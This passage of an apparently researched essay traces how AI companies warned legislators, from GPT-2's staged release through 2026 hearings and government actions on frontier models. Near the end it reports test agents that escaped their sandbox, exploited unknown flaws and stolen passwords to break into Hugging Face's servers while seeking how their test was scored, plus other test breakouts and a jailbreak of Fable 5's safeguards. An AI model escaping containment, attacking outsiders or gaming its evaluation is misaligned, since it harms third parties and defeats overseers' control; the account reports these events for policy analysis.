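Robin told Shevlane that AI researchers had to be part of any solution to the publishing problem, but that it wasn't clear they were the people who needed to solve misuse as a whole. OpenAI therefore addressed governments too. In the February post, it made a modest request that they consider monitoring AI's effects and measuring its progress more systematically, without specifying a budget or naming an agency.

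Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI's staff discussed the model with people in Congress, policymakers in defence and intelligence, and the Global Engagement Center, the part of the US State Department that countered foreign propaganda. Clark also testified to a House committee that June. Such meetings are evidence that officials paid attention, but they don't show whether anyone left more worried or whether an agency began to measure anything because of GPT-2.

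The staged release could not have given governments much time to prepare. Six months is long enough to hold a hearing, but a government would need far longer to set up an office and hire people who can test language models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which now does some of this testing, was set up only in November 2023. ChatGPT, released a year earlier, is a far more likely reason for its creation than the staged release of GPT-2.

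In his 2024 retrospective, *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark wrote that he had forgotten the post included a request for government monitoring, although he had spent the intervening years asking for the same thing. He had called for more money for NIST, testified to Congress and taken part in the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Government monitoring was the one proposal he still felt confident about, because much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities are improving.

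He had become warier of stronger measures. He criticized proposals to license AI developers, to make large open models harder to release, and to halt development worldwide. He argued that governments seldom give power back, so the power people give them today is the least they will hold in future. He also thought that advocates who believed they were saving humanity underestimated how unpopular their ideas were and how much opposition they would create. He advised pushing for a few measures that would be good in any future rather than relying on one confident forecast of the danger.

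Clark had a stake in this, because he co-founded a company that would need one of those licences. But GPT-2 illustrates his point. OpenAI's fear, a flood of machine-written fake news, hadn't come true by the time it published the full model. A law written in 2019 around that fear would have targeted models that students could soon build. A government office that measured AI capabilities would have been useful whether or not the fear was right. Clark's company has since moved towards the stronger measures, and by 2026 Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block releases.

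### The argument over whether OpenAI had been too cautious

In March 2025 OpenAI gave its own judgement of the GPT-2 release in a post about its approach to safety. It wrote that people who expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump can prepare only by practising on present systems, which means treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now expected AGI to develop gradually, and preferred to release systems, watch how people use them and improve the safeguards. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the argument that followed.

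Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He saw this as an early version of the gradual approach that the company now claimed to have discovered. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

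Shevlane's interviews took place years before this dispute and mostly support Brundage. Cameron said the policy staff expected progress to be rapid and to keep getting faster, and he didn't mention a sudden jump. But he worked on the same policy team as Brundage, so their accounts aren't independent. OpenAI's description is also partly fair. The staff deliberately chose more caution than the model's own power called for, because they wanted to practise before the stakes were high. Cameron said they had to start while the idea would still "seem like a big joke".

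Brundage was more concerned about how the new account would be used. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone with a safety concern counts as an alarmist until they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, while the company keeps releasing models. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to publish all of GPT-2 in February 2019, because nobody had misused it yet.

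## What did company leaders tell legislators, and were their warnings accurate?

AI companies have also warned governments directly. Between 2018 and 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic testified to Congress, attended closed Senate forums, briefed officials in private and addressed the UN Security Council. Most of what they said didn't depend on a model they had built, but their most specific warning did. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told the US Senate that AI might help people make biological weapons within two to three years, a period that has now ended.

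### What each setting allows

Witnesses at congressional hearings speak in public, often under oath, and legislators can question them. Anyone can compare the transcript with what happened years later. But time is short, and a witness can't describe anything that might help an attacker. At the hearing where Amodei gave his forecast, each senator had seven minutes at a time, according to Hendrix's (2023) transcript. Amodei wrote that he was describing his biology findings "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered interested senators a fuller private briefing.

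In a private briefing, a company can share such details or demonstrate a model, as Jack Clark did with Claude for the Congressional AI Caucus, but outsiders can't check what the officials saw or how they reacted. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials and that all of them found the results disquieting, but the public has only his word for that. If a briefing is classified, the government can also compare the company's findings with secret intelligence, but a legislator alarmed by the evidence can't cite it when arguing for a law.

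In 2023, Chuck Schumer held closed forums where senators heard from companies and their critics together. People may speak more freely there, but they aren't under oath, and the public mostly has to rely on their written statements.

### Clark's testimony before ChatGPT

In April 2018 Clark told a House subcommittee that OpenAI's Dota 2 project, which built AI players for a complicated video game, demonstrated what powerful AI systems can do. He mentioned the project only briefly and relied mainly on public evidence that programs for identifying objects in photographs had improved from about 85 per cent accuracy in 2012 to about 98 per cent five years later.

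He asked for more doctoral fellowships, a workshop with officials on malicious uses of AI, and a government body to measure AI progress. He suggested giving this last job to NIST or reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for the government between 1972 and 1995. He also told the legislators that even if he and the other witnesses meant well, legislators would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it themselves.

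Clark testified twice more in June 2019. On the 13th he appeared at the House intelligence committee's hearing on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people. OpenAI was then four months into the staged release of GPT-2. Clark wrote that OpenAI had developed the model as part of its research towards AGI, to see what abilities would emerge when it trained a simple system on a large amount of text. If OpenAI had built GPT-2 to warn legislators, he would have had every reason to tell them. His account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI trained the model for research.

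To show the risk of deepfakes, Clark could cite publicly available tools instead of an OpenAI model. While preparing his testimony, he found free tools for making deepfakes online, some of which ran in a web browser. A desktop computer with a good graphics card was enough. He warned that fakes would become cheaper and more convincing, and that few technical defences would work by themselves. He suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually be needed, but for the time being he asked for better measurement, public education and a group of experts inside government who could assess AI progress.

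On 26 June Clark presented the compute graph to the House science committee and said the country needed the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI. He thought most of the harm at that time came from careless development, such as training a system on unrepresentative photographs, and that failures of the learning algorithms might matter more later.

### The Senate in 2023

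Clark's warning about fakes held up well. Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, and its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal said it would have been really frightening if the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. At the July hearing, he recalled that the recording had deeply frightened many people who heard it.

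A senator gave the most vivid demonstration at the hearing. The committee's other leader, Josh Hawley, said they couldn't have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology hadn't yet come to wide public attention. By his account, the public success of products like ChatGPT brought AI to the Senate. The hearing took place six months after ChatGPT's release, though OpenAI had been briefing Congress since 2018.

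Altman was fairly reassuring about OpenAI's released tools, saying their benefits vastly outweighed the risks. He mentioned GPT-4 mainly as an example of careful testing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) reported that OpenAI had delayed the model's release for more than six months. But Altman also suggested a drastic step, licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Christina Montgomery of IBM, sitting beside him, instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself.

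Amodei testified in July with two professors, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. He sorted the risks by how soon they would arrive. He thought the danger of AI escaping human control was real but too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and that they could practise on nearer risks. He concentrated on risks that might arise in two to three years, above all those involving biology.

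Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help with the harder steps of making a biological weapon, which require knowledge people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei asked Congress to protect the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models. He also asked it to require every new model to pass safety tests before release and to fund more research on testing. He warned that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, but said this might be necessary.

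Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley followed up on the warning about biological weapons in his first round of questions, though the concerns they raised instead were reasonable. Blumenthal first asked all three witnesses about the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses Congress's attention better than an election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at 300 million dollars and at least 10 per cent. Both senators had said they were alarmed, and Blumenthal wanted to write enforceable laws, but Hawley complained that the Senate had talked for years about controlling big technology companies and done nothing.

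At Schumer's forum on AI risk that December, Jared Kaplan was more cautious than Amodei had been. He admitted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong. Kaplan based his argument on the scaling laws, and added that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or a particle accelerator, which left plenty of room to scale further. He also told the senators that safety research, if it needs large models, might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, a trade-off that Amodei's testimony had left out. He presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, as a possible prototype for regulation.

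### Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, his first appearance before Congress in two years. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that America's AI efforts should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. In June 2026 he told the leaders of the G7, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to extracts OpenAI gave to the press, quoted in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Three months later he and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

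| Date | Audience | What Altman asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US Senate | An agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with testing before release |
| May 2025 | US Senate | That ill-considered rules not slow American AI down |
| June 2026 | G7 leaders | That governments set global standards for deploying AI |
| September 2026 | UN Security Council | International standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them |

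In 2025 he gave competition as his reason for warning against too much regulation. The hearing was about beating China in AI, and slow American companies might lose. He had already told senators in 2023 that American leadership was critical, but he was then using the point to support a call for regulation. A person could hold both positions, since he objected only to ill-considered rules, but a senator who listened to him in both years would have come away with a different idea each time of what to do.

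The senators who questioned Altman in 2023 wanted safeguards, whereas Fortune described those in 2025 as largely friendly and deferential. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have told each committee the part of his view that it wanted to hear. OpenAI's interests were also a factor, since a licensing agency would have had power over its releases.

OpenAI's models became much more capable between the 2023 and 2025 hearings, but Altman asked for less regulation at the second. That is not what we would expect if stronger models led their makers to give stronger warnings. Even when he spoke at the Security Council, by which time OpenAI had far stronger models, he didn't again propose an agency that could stop a company from releasing one.

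### The UN Security Council in 2026

France called the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 during the General Assembly. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. At the 2026 meeting, Altman told the Council that people could lose control of the future to AI, and Amodei said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

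Amodei's requests were more specific than Altman's. Zee News' "Too powerful, too intimidating" reported that he proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, a system for alerting other countries to serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's promises. Without verification, a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have little reason to keep its own promises.

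Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), both had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. The releases gave listeners a reason to wonder how urgent the danger was, though they don't make the warnings false. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States, the most powerful member of the Council, rejected any global scheme to control AI.

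### Did the biology forecast come true?

Amodei wrote in July 2023 that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the models of two to three years later (July 2025 to July 2026) suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack, if developers didn't put appropriate safeguards in place. He wrote that this would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

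Spoken and reported versions of Amodei's forecast left out some of its qualifications. In his spoken remarks, Amodei omitted the condition about safeguards. Blumenthal, who had read the written version, told the hearing that several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers in two years, and that they might come sooner. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a fear of new bioweapons "in as little as two years". Someone who heard only these versions would have expected the danger sooner, and with more certainty, than Amodei's written forecast justified.

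The extrapolation was also less straightforward than he made it sound. He said that an AI system's power is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Taking the lowest and then the highest of these rates, power would grow each year by a factor of

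$$2\times\sqrt{2}\times2\approx5.7\qquad\text{or}\qquad5\times2\times2=20$$

Two years at the slower rate gives a 32-fold increase, and three years at the faster rate gives an 8,000-fold increase. Amodei could not predict from either number which steps in biology a model would be able to explain, so he had to rely on the study with biosecurity experts and on his own judgement that the remaining gaps would close.

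Developers' classifications fit his timing well. In May 2025, two months before the period he gave began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biological risk. Both companies called this a precaution, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The companies were judging their own products, and their classifications show only that the danger had become hard to rule out, not that the models could fill in every missing step.

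The best experimental evidence points the other way. In February 2026 researchers published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, those with AI did not do significantly better than those without. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and it tested models from the start of Amodei's period. It also measured something slightly different from what he had forecast, since a model might explain every step correctly and a beginner might still fail at the bench for lack of practice. But Amodei was worried that AI would let many more people carry out an attack, and how real beginners perform is better evidence about that than the quality of a model's answers.

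Anthropic reported a stronger finding in June 2026, in its system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers have money and probably experts, whereas the 2023 forecast was about people who lack them. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. That threshold requires more capability than Amodei predicted in 2023, so the model's failure to reach it doesn't show that his forecast was wrong.

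The absence of a large AI-assisted attack is weak evidence for or against the forecast. Companies put safeguards on their models, so the condition in the forecast never fully applied. A "substantial risk" can also be real without leading to a disaster. If Amodei meant a 30 per cent chance, for example, the models would still probably have lacked the predicted capability. This makes the forecast hard to disprove.

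The forecast was roughly right about when developers would have to start treating their models as a possible biological danger. It's still unproven that by July 2026 an unprotected model could supply everything a novice lacked. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which would be the fairest test. Amodei has repeated the warning. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quoted him telling the Security Council that AI could enable bioterrorists to make weapons.

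### Did the witnesses need to have built a model?

This account covers nine appearances by Clark, Altman, Amodei and Kaplan, from Clark's in April 2018 to the UN briefing. Only two included a warning based mainly on what the speaker's company had found by testing its own model. Clark described GPT-2 in one, and Amodei described a biology study in the other. In the other seven, the speakers relied on public research, trends in computing power or general arguments, or, like Altman in 2025, weren't mainly giving a warning.

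Even the biology study required only access to a strong model, which researchers can have without training one. Amodei himself said it would be natural for governments and independent groups to take the lead in such testing. His written testimony noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, had already raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023. Anthropic added evidence that existing models could already do part of the work.

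The two professors who testified beside Amodei hadn't built a frontier model, and they were at least as alarmed as he was. Bengio told the senators that human-level AI, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years off. He said in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had also revised their estimates. Bengio asked for licences, independent audits and limits on who can use powerful systems, which was more than Amodei had requested.

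Bengio's case partly supports people who favour demonstrations. He said the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, so a working system did change the mind of an expert who already knew the research. But he learned of the leap from a product on public sale, without a special briefing.

Russell's argument depended less on recent models. He had spent most of the previous decade working on how to control machines more capable than people, and he reminded the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines might take control. He said humanity had responded as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received an out-of-office reply, but he believed people had now come back and read the email. If he's right, governments had 70 years to consider Turing's warning and began to listen only when chatbots made it look plausible.

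By 2026 the independent witnesses were also disputing the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Bengio told the Security Council not to accept it, because the race "is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' own choices. Altman partly agreed, saying he didn't believe OpenAI was locked into a race in which it couldn't slow down. That is hard to reconcile with his 2025 argument against slowing American companies down.

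Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Council its most concrete evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into his company's systems. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American models were more restricted in what they would do. Altman and Amodei had come to ask for common standards and safeguards, but Delangue concluded that the world needs open-source AI more than ever.

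## Have governments acted after seeing more capable models?

Governments have reacted strongly to some AI models and hardly at all to others, and how strongly they reacted hasn't depended much on how capable the model was. The table covers the main cases since 2020. Its last column leaves out voluntary measures, such as the testing the United States set up in 2026.

| Release or event | How officials reacted | Binding action that followed |
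|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | Little sign of interest | None |
| ChatGPT, November 2022, and GPT-4, March 2023 | Hearings and the Bletchley summit | Chinese rules (August 2023), US order (October 2023), EU rules on general-purpose models (agreed December 2023) |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | US alarm about losing to China | Restrictions on the app, mainly on government devices |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Some reassurance | None |
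| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Urgent meeting with bank chiefs, then an order on voluntary testing | None on developers |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Fear that users could get round its safeguards | Export controls, lifted after 18 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Bills, a Senate inquiry and a hearing | None by early October |

### GPT-3, ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and no government seems to have made a rule because of it. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act that winter to coordinate federal AI research, but its sponsors had already introduced the House version in March 2020. The European Commission proposed its AI Act almost a year after GPT-3 came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and included no rules for general-purpose models.

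ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, got officials' attention. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023.

Much of this jump in attention came from how OpenAI released ChatGPT, and little came from improved capability. The underlying model had finished its main training in early 2022, and programmers could already pay to use similar models through OpenAI's API. OpenAI trained the model further to hold a conversation and put it on a free website, where any legislator could try it without help.

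GPT-4 was a real advance, but its effect on officials is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. Officials were also hearing from worried experts at the time. Eight days after GPT-4's release, scientists including Yoshua Bengio published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models.

The first binding responses addressed other dangers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. China published draft rules for public AI services in April and brought them into force in August. The rules require companies, among other things, to keep politically forbidden content out of their models' output.

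In the United States, seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the order applied mainly to the government. Its main requirement for developers was to report on their largest training runs.

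Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president was impressed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, by learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and by a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Neither the fakes nor the film required a frontier model.

In April 2023, the British government set aside £100 million for a group to study these models, and on 1 and 2 November it held a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration is good evidence of concern, but it was not binding. The British group became the institute that now tests models before release with the developers' consent.

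The European Union went furthest. ChatGPT probably made its rules on general-purpose AI stronger, though member states had already been discussing such rules since 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. They lost most of that argument in December. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT came out.

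ChatGPT had this effect in Europe because the Commission's bill was already before legislators when the public became interested. Kingdon would have called this a policy window with a solution already available. Without the bill, the EU would have had to start drafting in 2023. A measure that is quick to write can be easy to reverse, as Biden's executive order was when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

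### Stronger models and weaker rules in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so the decision was not a response to any particular model. Between July and the revocation, OpenAI had shown o1 and o3, models trained to work through a problem in many steps, which were far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. The new administration revoked the order despite having more evidence of what AI could do than Biden had in 2023.

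On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 came close to o1 on many tests, and anyone could download its weights. A week later Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said it had to concentrate on winning. In February Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices, out of concern for personal or official data.

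R1 alerted the US government to the danger of falling behind. The race models in an earlier section allow for this failure, in which a government sees a strong model and speeds up. But Trump had wanted less regulation before R1 appeared, so R1 strengthened his policy rather than creating it.

A weak launch can also calm officials down. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took this as evidence against predictions of a sudden leap to AGI. The newsletter Transformer argued that the launch's biggest effect might be to give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". It said that GPT-4, o1 and o3 had done a lot to get officials discussing regulation and AGI, and that GPT-5 might have undone much of that.

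Sacks would have had less reason for comfort if he had looked at METR's measurements. GPT-5 could handle tasks about 60 times as long as GPT-4 could, in line with the trend of rapid growth. But people compared GPT-5 with what OpenAI had led them to expect. The gains had also become harder for non-experts to see. Anyone could tell within minutes that ChatGPT was new, whereas the later reasoning models mostly improved at problems that take some training in science or programming to appreciate.

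If officials' concern rises and falls with each launch, a developer can't rely on launches to keep them alert. But the evidence that GPT-5's launch affected officials' concern is thin. It consists mainly of one adviser's public comments, and no government is known to have dropped a rule because of them. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's transparency law, less than eight weeks after the launch. That law grew out of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 and an expert report he then commissioned, so no model's reception had much influence on it.

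### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not offer it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. According to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*, Anthropic claimed it had already found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, some of them decades old.

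Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Google, access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before other developers had models as strong. Its stated reason for restricting the release was to give defenders time. Alerting officials was also part of the plan, since Anthropic had already discussed the model's abilities in attack and defence with the US government. A source close to the company told Fox News that the company had briefed senior officials, but didn't name their agencies.

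That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with the heads of the largest American banks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend, but his bank already had access to the model. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

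This response was faster and more senior than the response to any earlier AI model. It was also fairly easy to arrange, because most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings, according to a source who spoke to Reuters (Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model*). Bessent was also specifically worried about the systems that move money between banks, which are part of a Treasury secretary's responsibilities. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending payments.

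Powell helped to warn the banks about a model that the Federal Reserve's own staff couldn't try. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Fed still lacked access at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions used the time to repair their systems. The model's existence and Anthropic's description of specific flaws the model had found seem to have been enough for officials to act. This suggests that officials don't always need to see a demonstration for themselves, although it also means they depended heavily on what Anthropic told them.

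### An order that asks for volunteers

The White House spent the next eight weeks arguing over what to do. Its officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reported that an early draft would have required testing before release. A later draft made testing voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model.

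Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but pulled out the same day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes this to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left the administration and reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to put anything in the way of America's lead over China.

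On 2 June, the president signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that crosses a threshold on this test becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and may consult officials on who those partners should be. The order also put the Treasury in charge of setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

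The order required federal agencies to improve their own defences within 30 days. But it puts no duty on developers, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for any compulsory licence or approval. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a large change of direction, which is a fair description of the politics, but the legal change was smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models for voluntary government tests for a few years, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

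After Trump signed the order, Amodei published the essay in which he found officials more open to acting. He welcomed the order as an incremental step but worried that such early measures were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He wanted compulsory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The order covers only cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos Preview had made vivid. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

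If Amodei is right that good rules were hard to design before the risks took shape, an earlier demonstration would have helped less than supporters of the alerting argument suppose. Officials who became concerned in 2023 could have passed transparency laws, and perhaps built up agencies able to test models, but they couldn't have written the rules he wanted in 2026.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The first binding US restriction on a particular model came ten days after the order but was not issued under it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a newer Mythos model, with safeguards that blocked questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter imposing export controls. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the unrestricted Mythos 5 without US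 permission. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government never published its evidence, so the public can't check either side's account of the danger.

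According to a Financial Times report summarized in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, the restrictions followed warnings from Amazon and other companies about jailbreaks. The restrictions were the strictest action of the year, and the warnings were about a product on general sale. Anthropic's restricted release and briefings in April hadn't led to anything comparable.

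The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) called the episode the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. It also noted doubts about whether export controls can lawfully be used this way. In May 2025, the department had announced that it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

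The American attempt to contain a model gave Britain another reason to want its own AI supply. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

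While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026), citing a report by Axios, traced the request to the president's cyber and science offices and called it the first US attempt to limit a frontier model before its public release. OpenAI agreed and confirmed the request on 26 June, though it said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

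This was a request, so it doesn't count as binding, though OpenAI had good reason to agree after watching Anthropic lose its best models for two weeks. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) described confusion among AI companies over which agency was in charge, since the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic and the White House had approached OpenAI. The voluntary framework from the June order didn't exist yet, so officials were alarmed but had no procedure to follow, and they improvised. Brad Carson, who runs a political action committee in favour of AI safety, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

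### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 officials faced a real accident. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour to see the most the models could do.

HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* describes how the models got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off part of OpenAI's computer system. Its only outside link was a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen passwords and more unknown flaws to run their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, which they had reasoned might hold material for the test. METR investigated and reported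 in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than a briefing or a restricted release does, because it was sudden, it harmed a company, and the public heard about it at almost the same time as most officials. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that policymakers had often treated such abilities as a future concern and could no longer do so.

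Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing.

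The bill addresses the public image of a rogue machine more than what went wrong in July. OpenAI could presumably have switched off its own test, but it didn't realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later. The 15-day deadline wouldn't have made it disclose the attack sooner either, since it went public eight days after the attack ended. A rule on how developers must seal off and monitor dangerous tests would have been more relevant. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported that two other House members proposed security standards for AI agents in September, which comes closer to such a rule.

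Several politicians used the attack to promote measures they already supported. Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?* noted that Moran had introduced a bill the month before on reporting AI incidents. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to give more resources to the federal centre that tests models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken out of tests three times, and Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and urged Congress to pass an oversight bill she and Obernolte had written.

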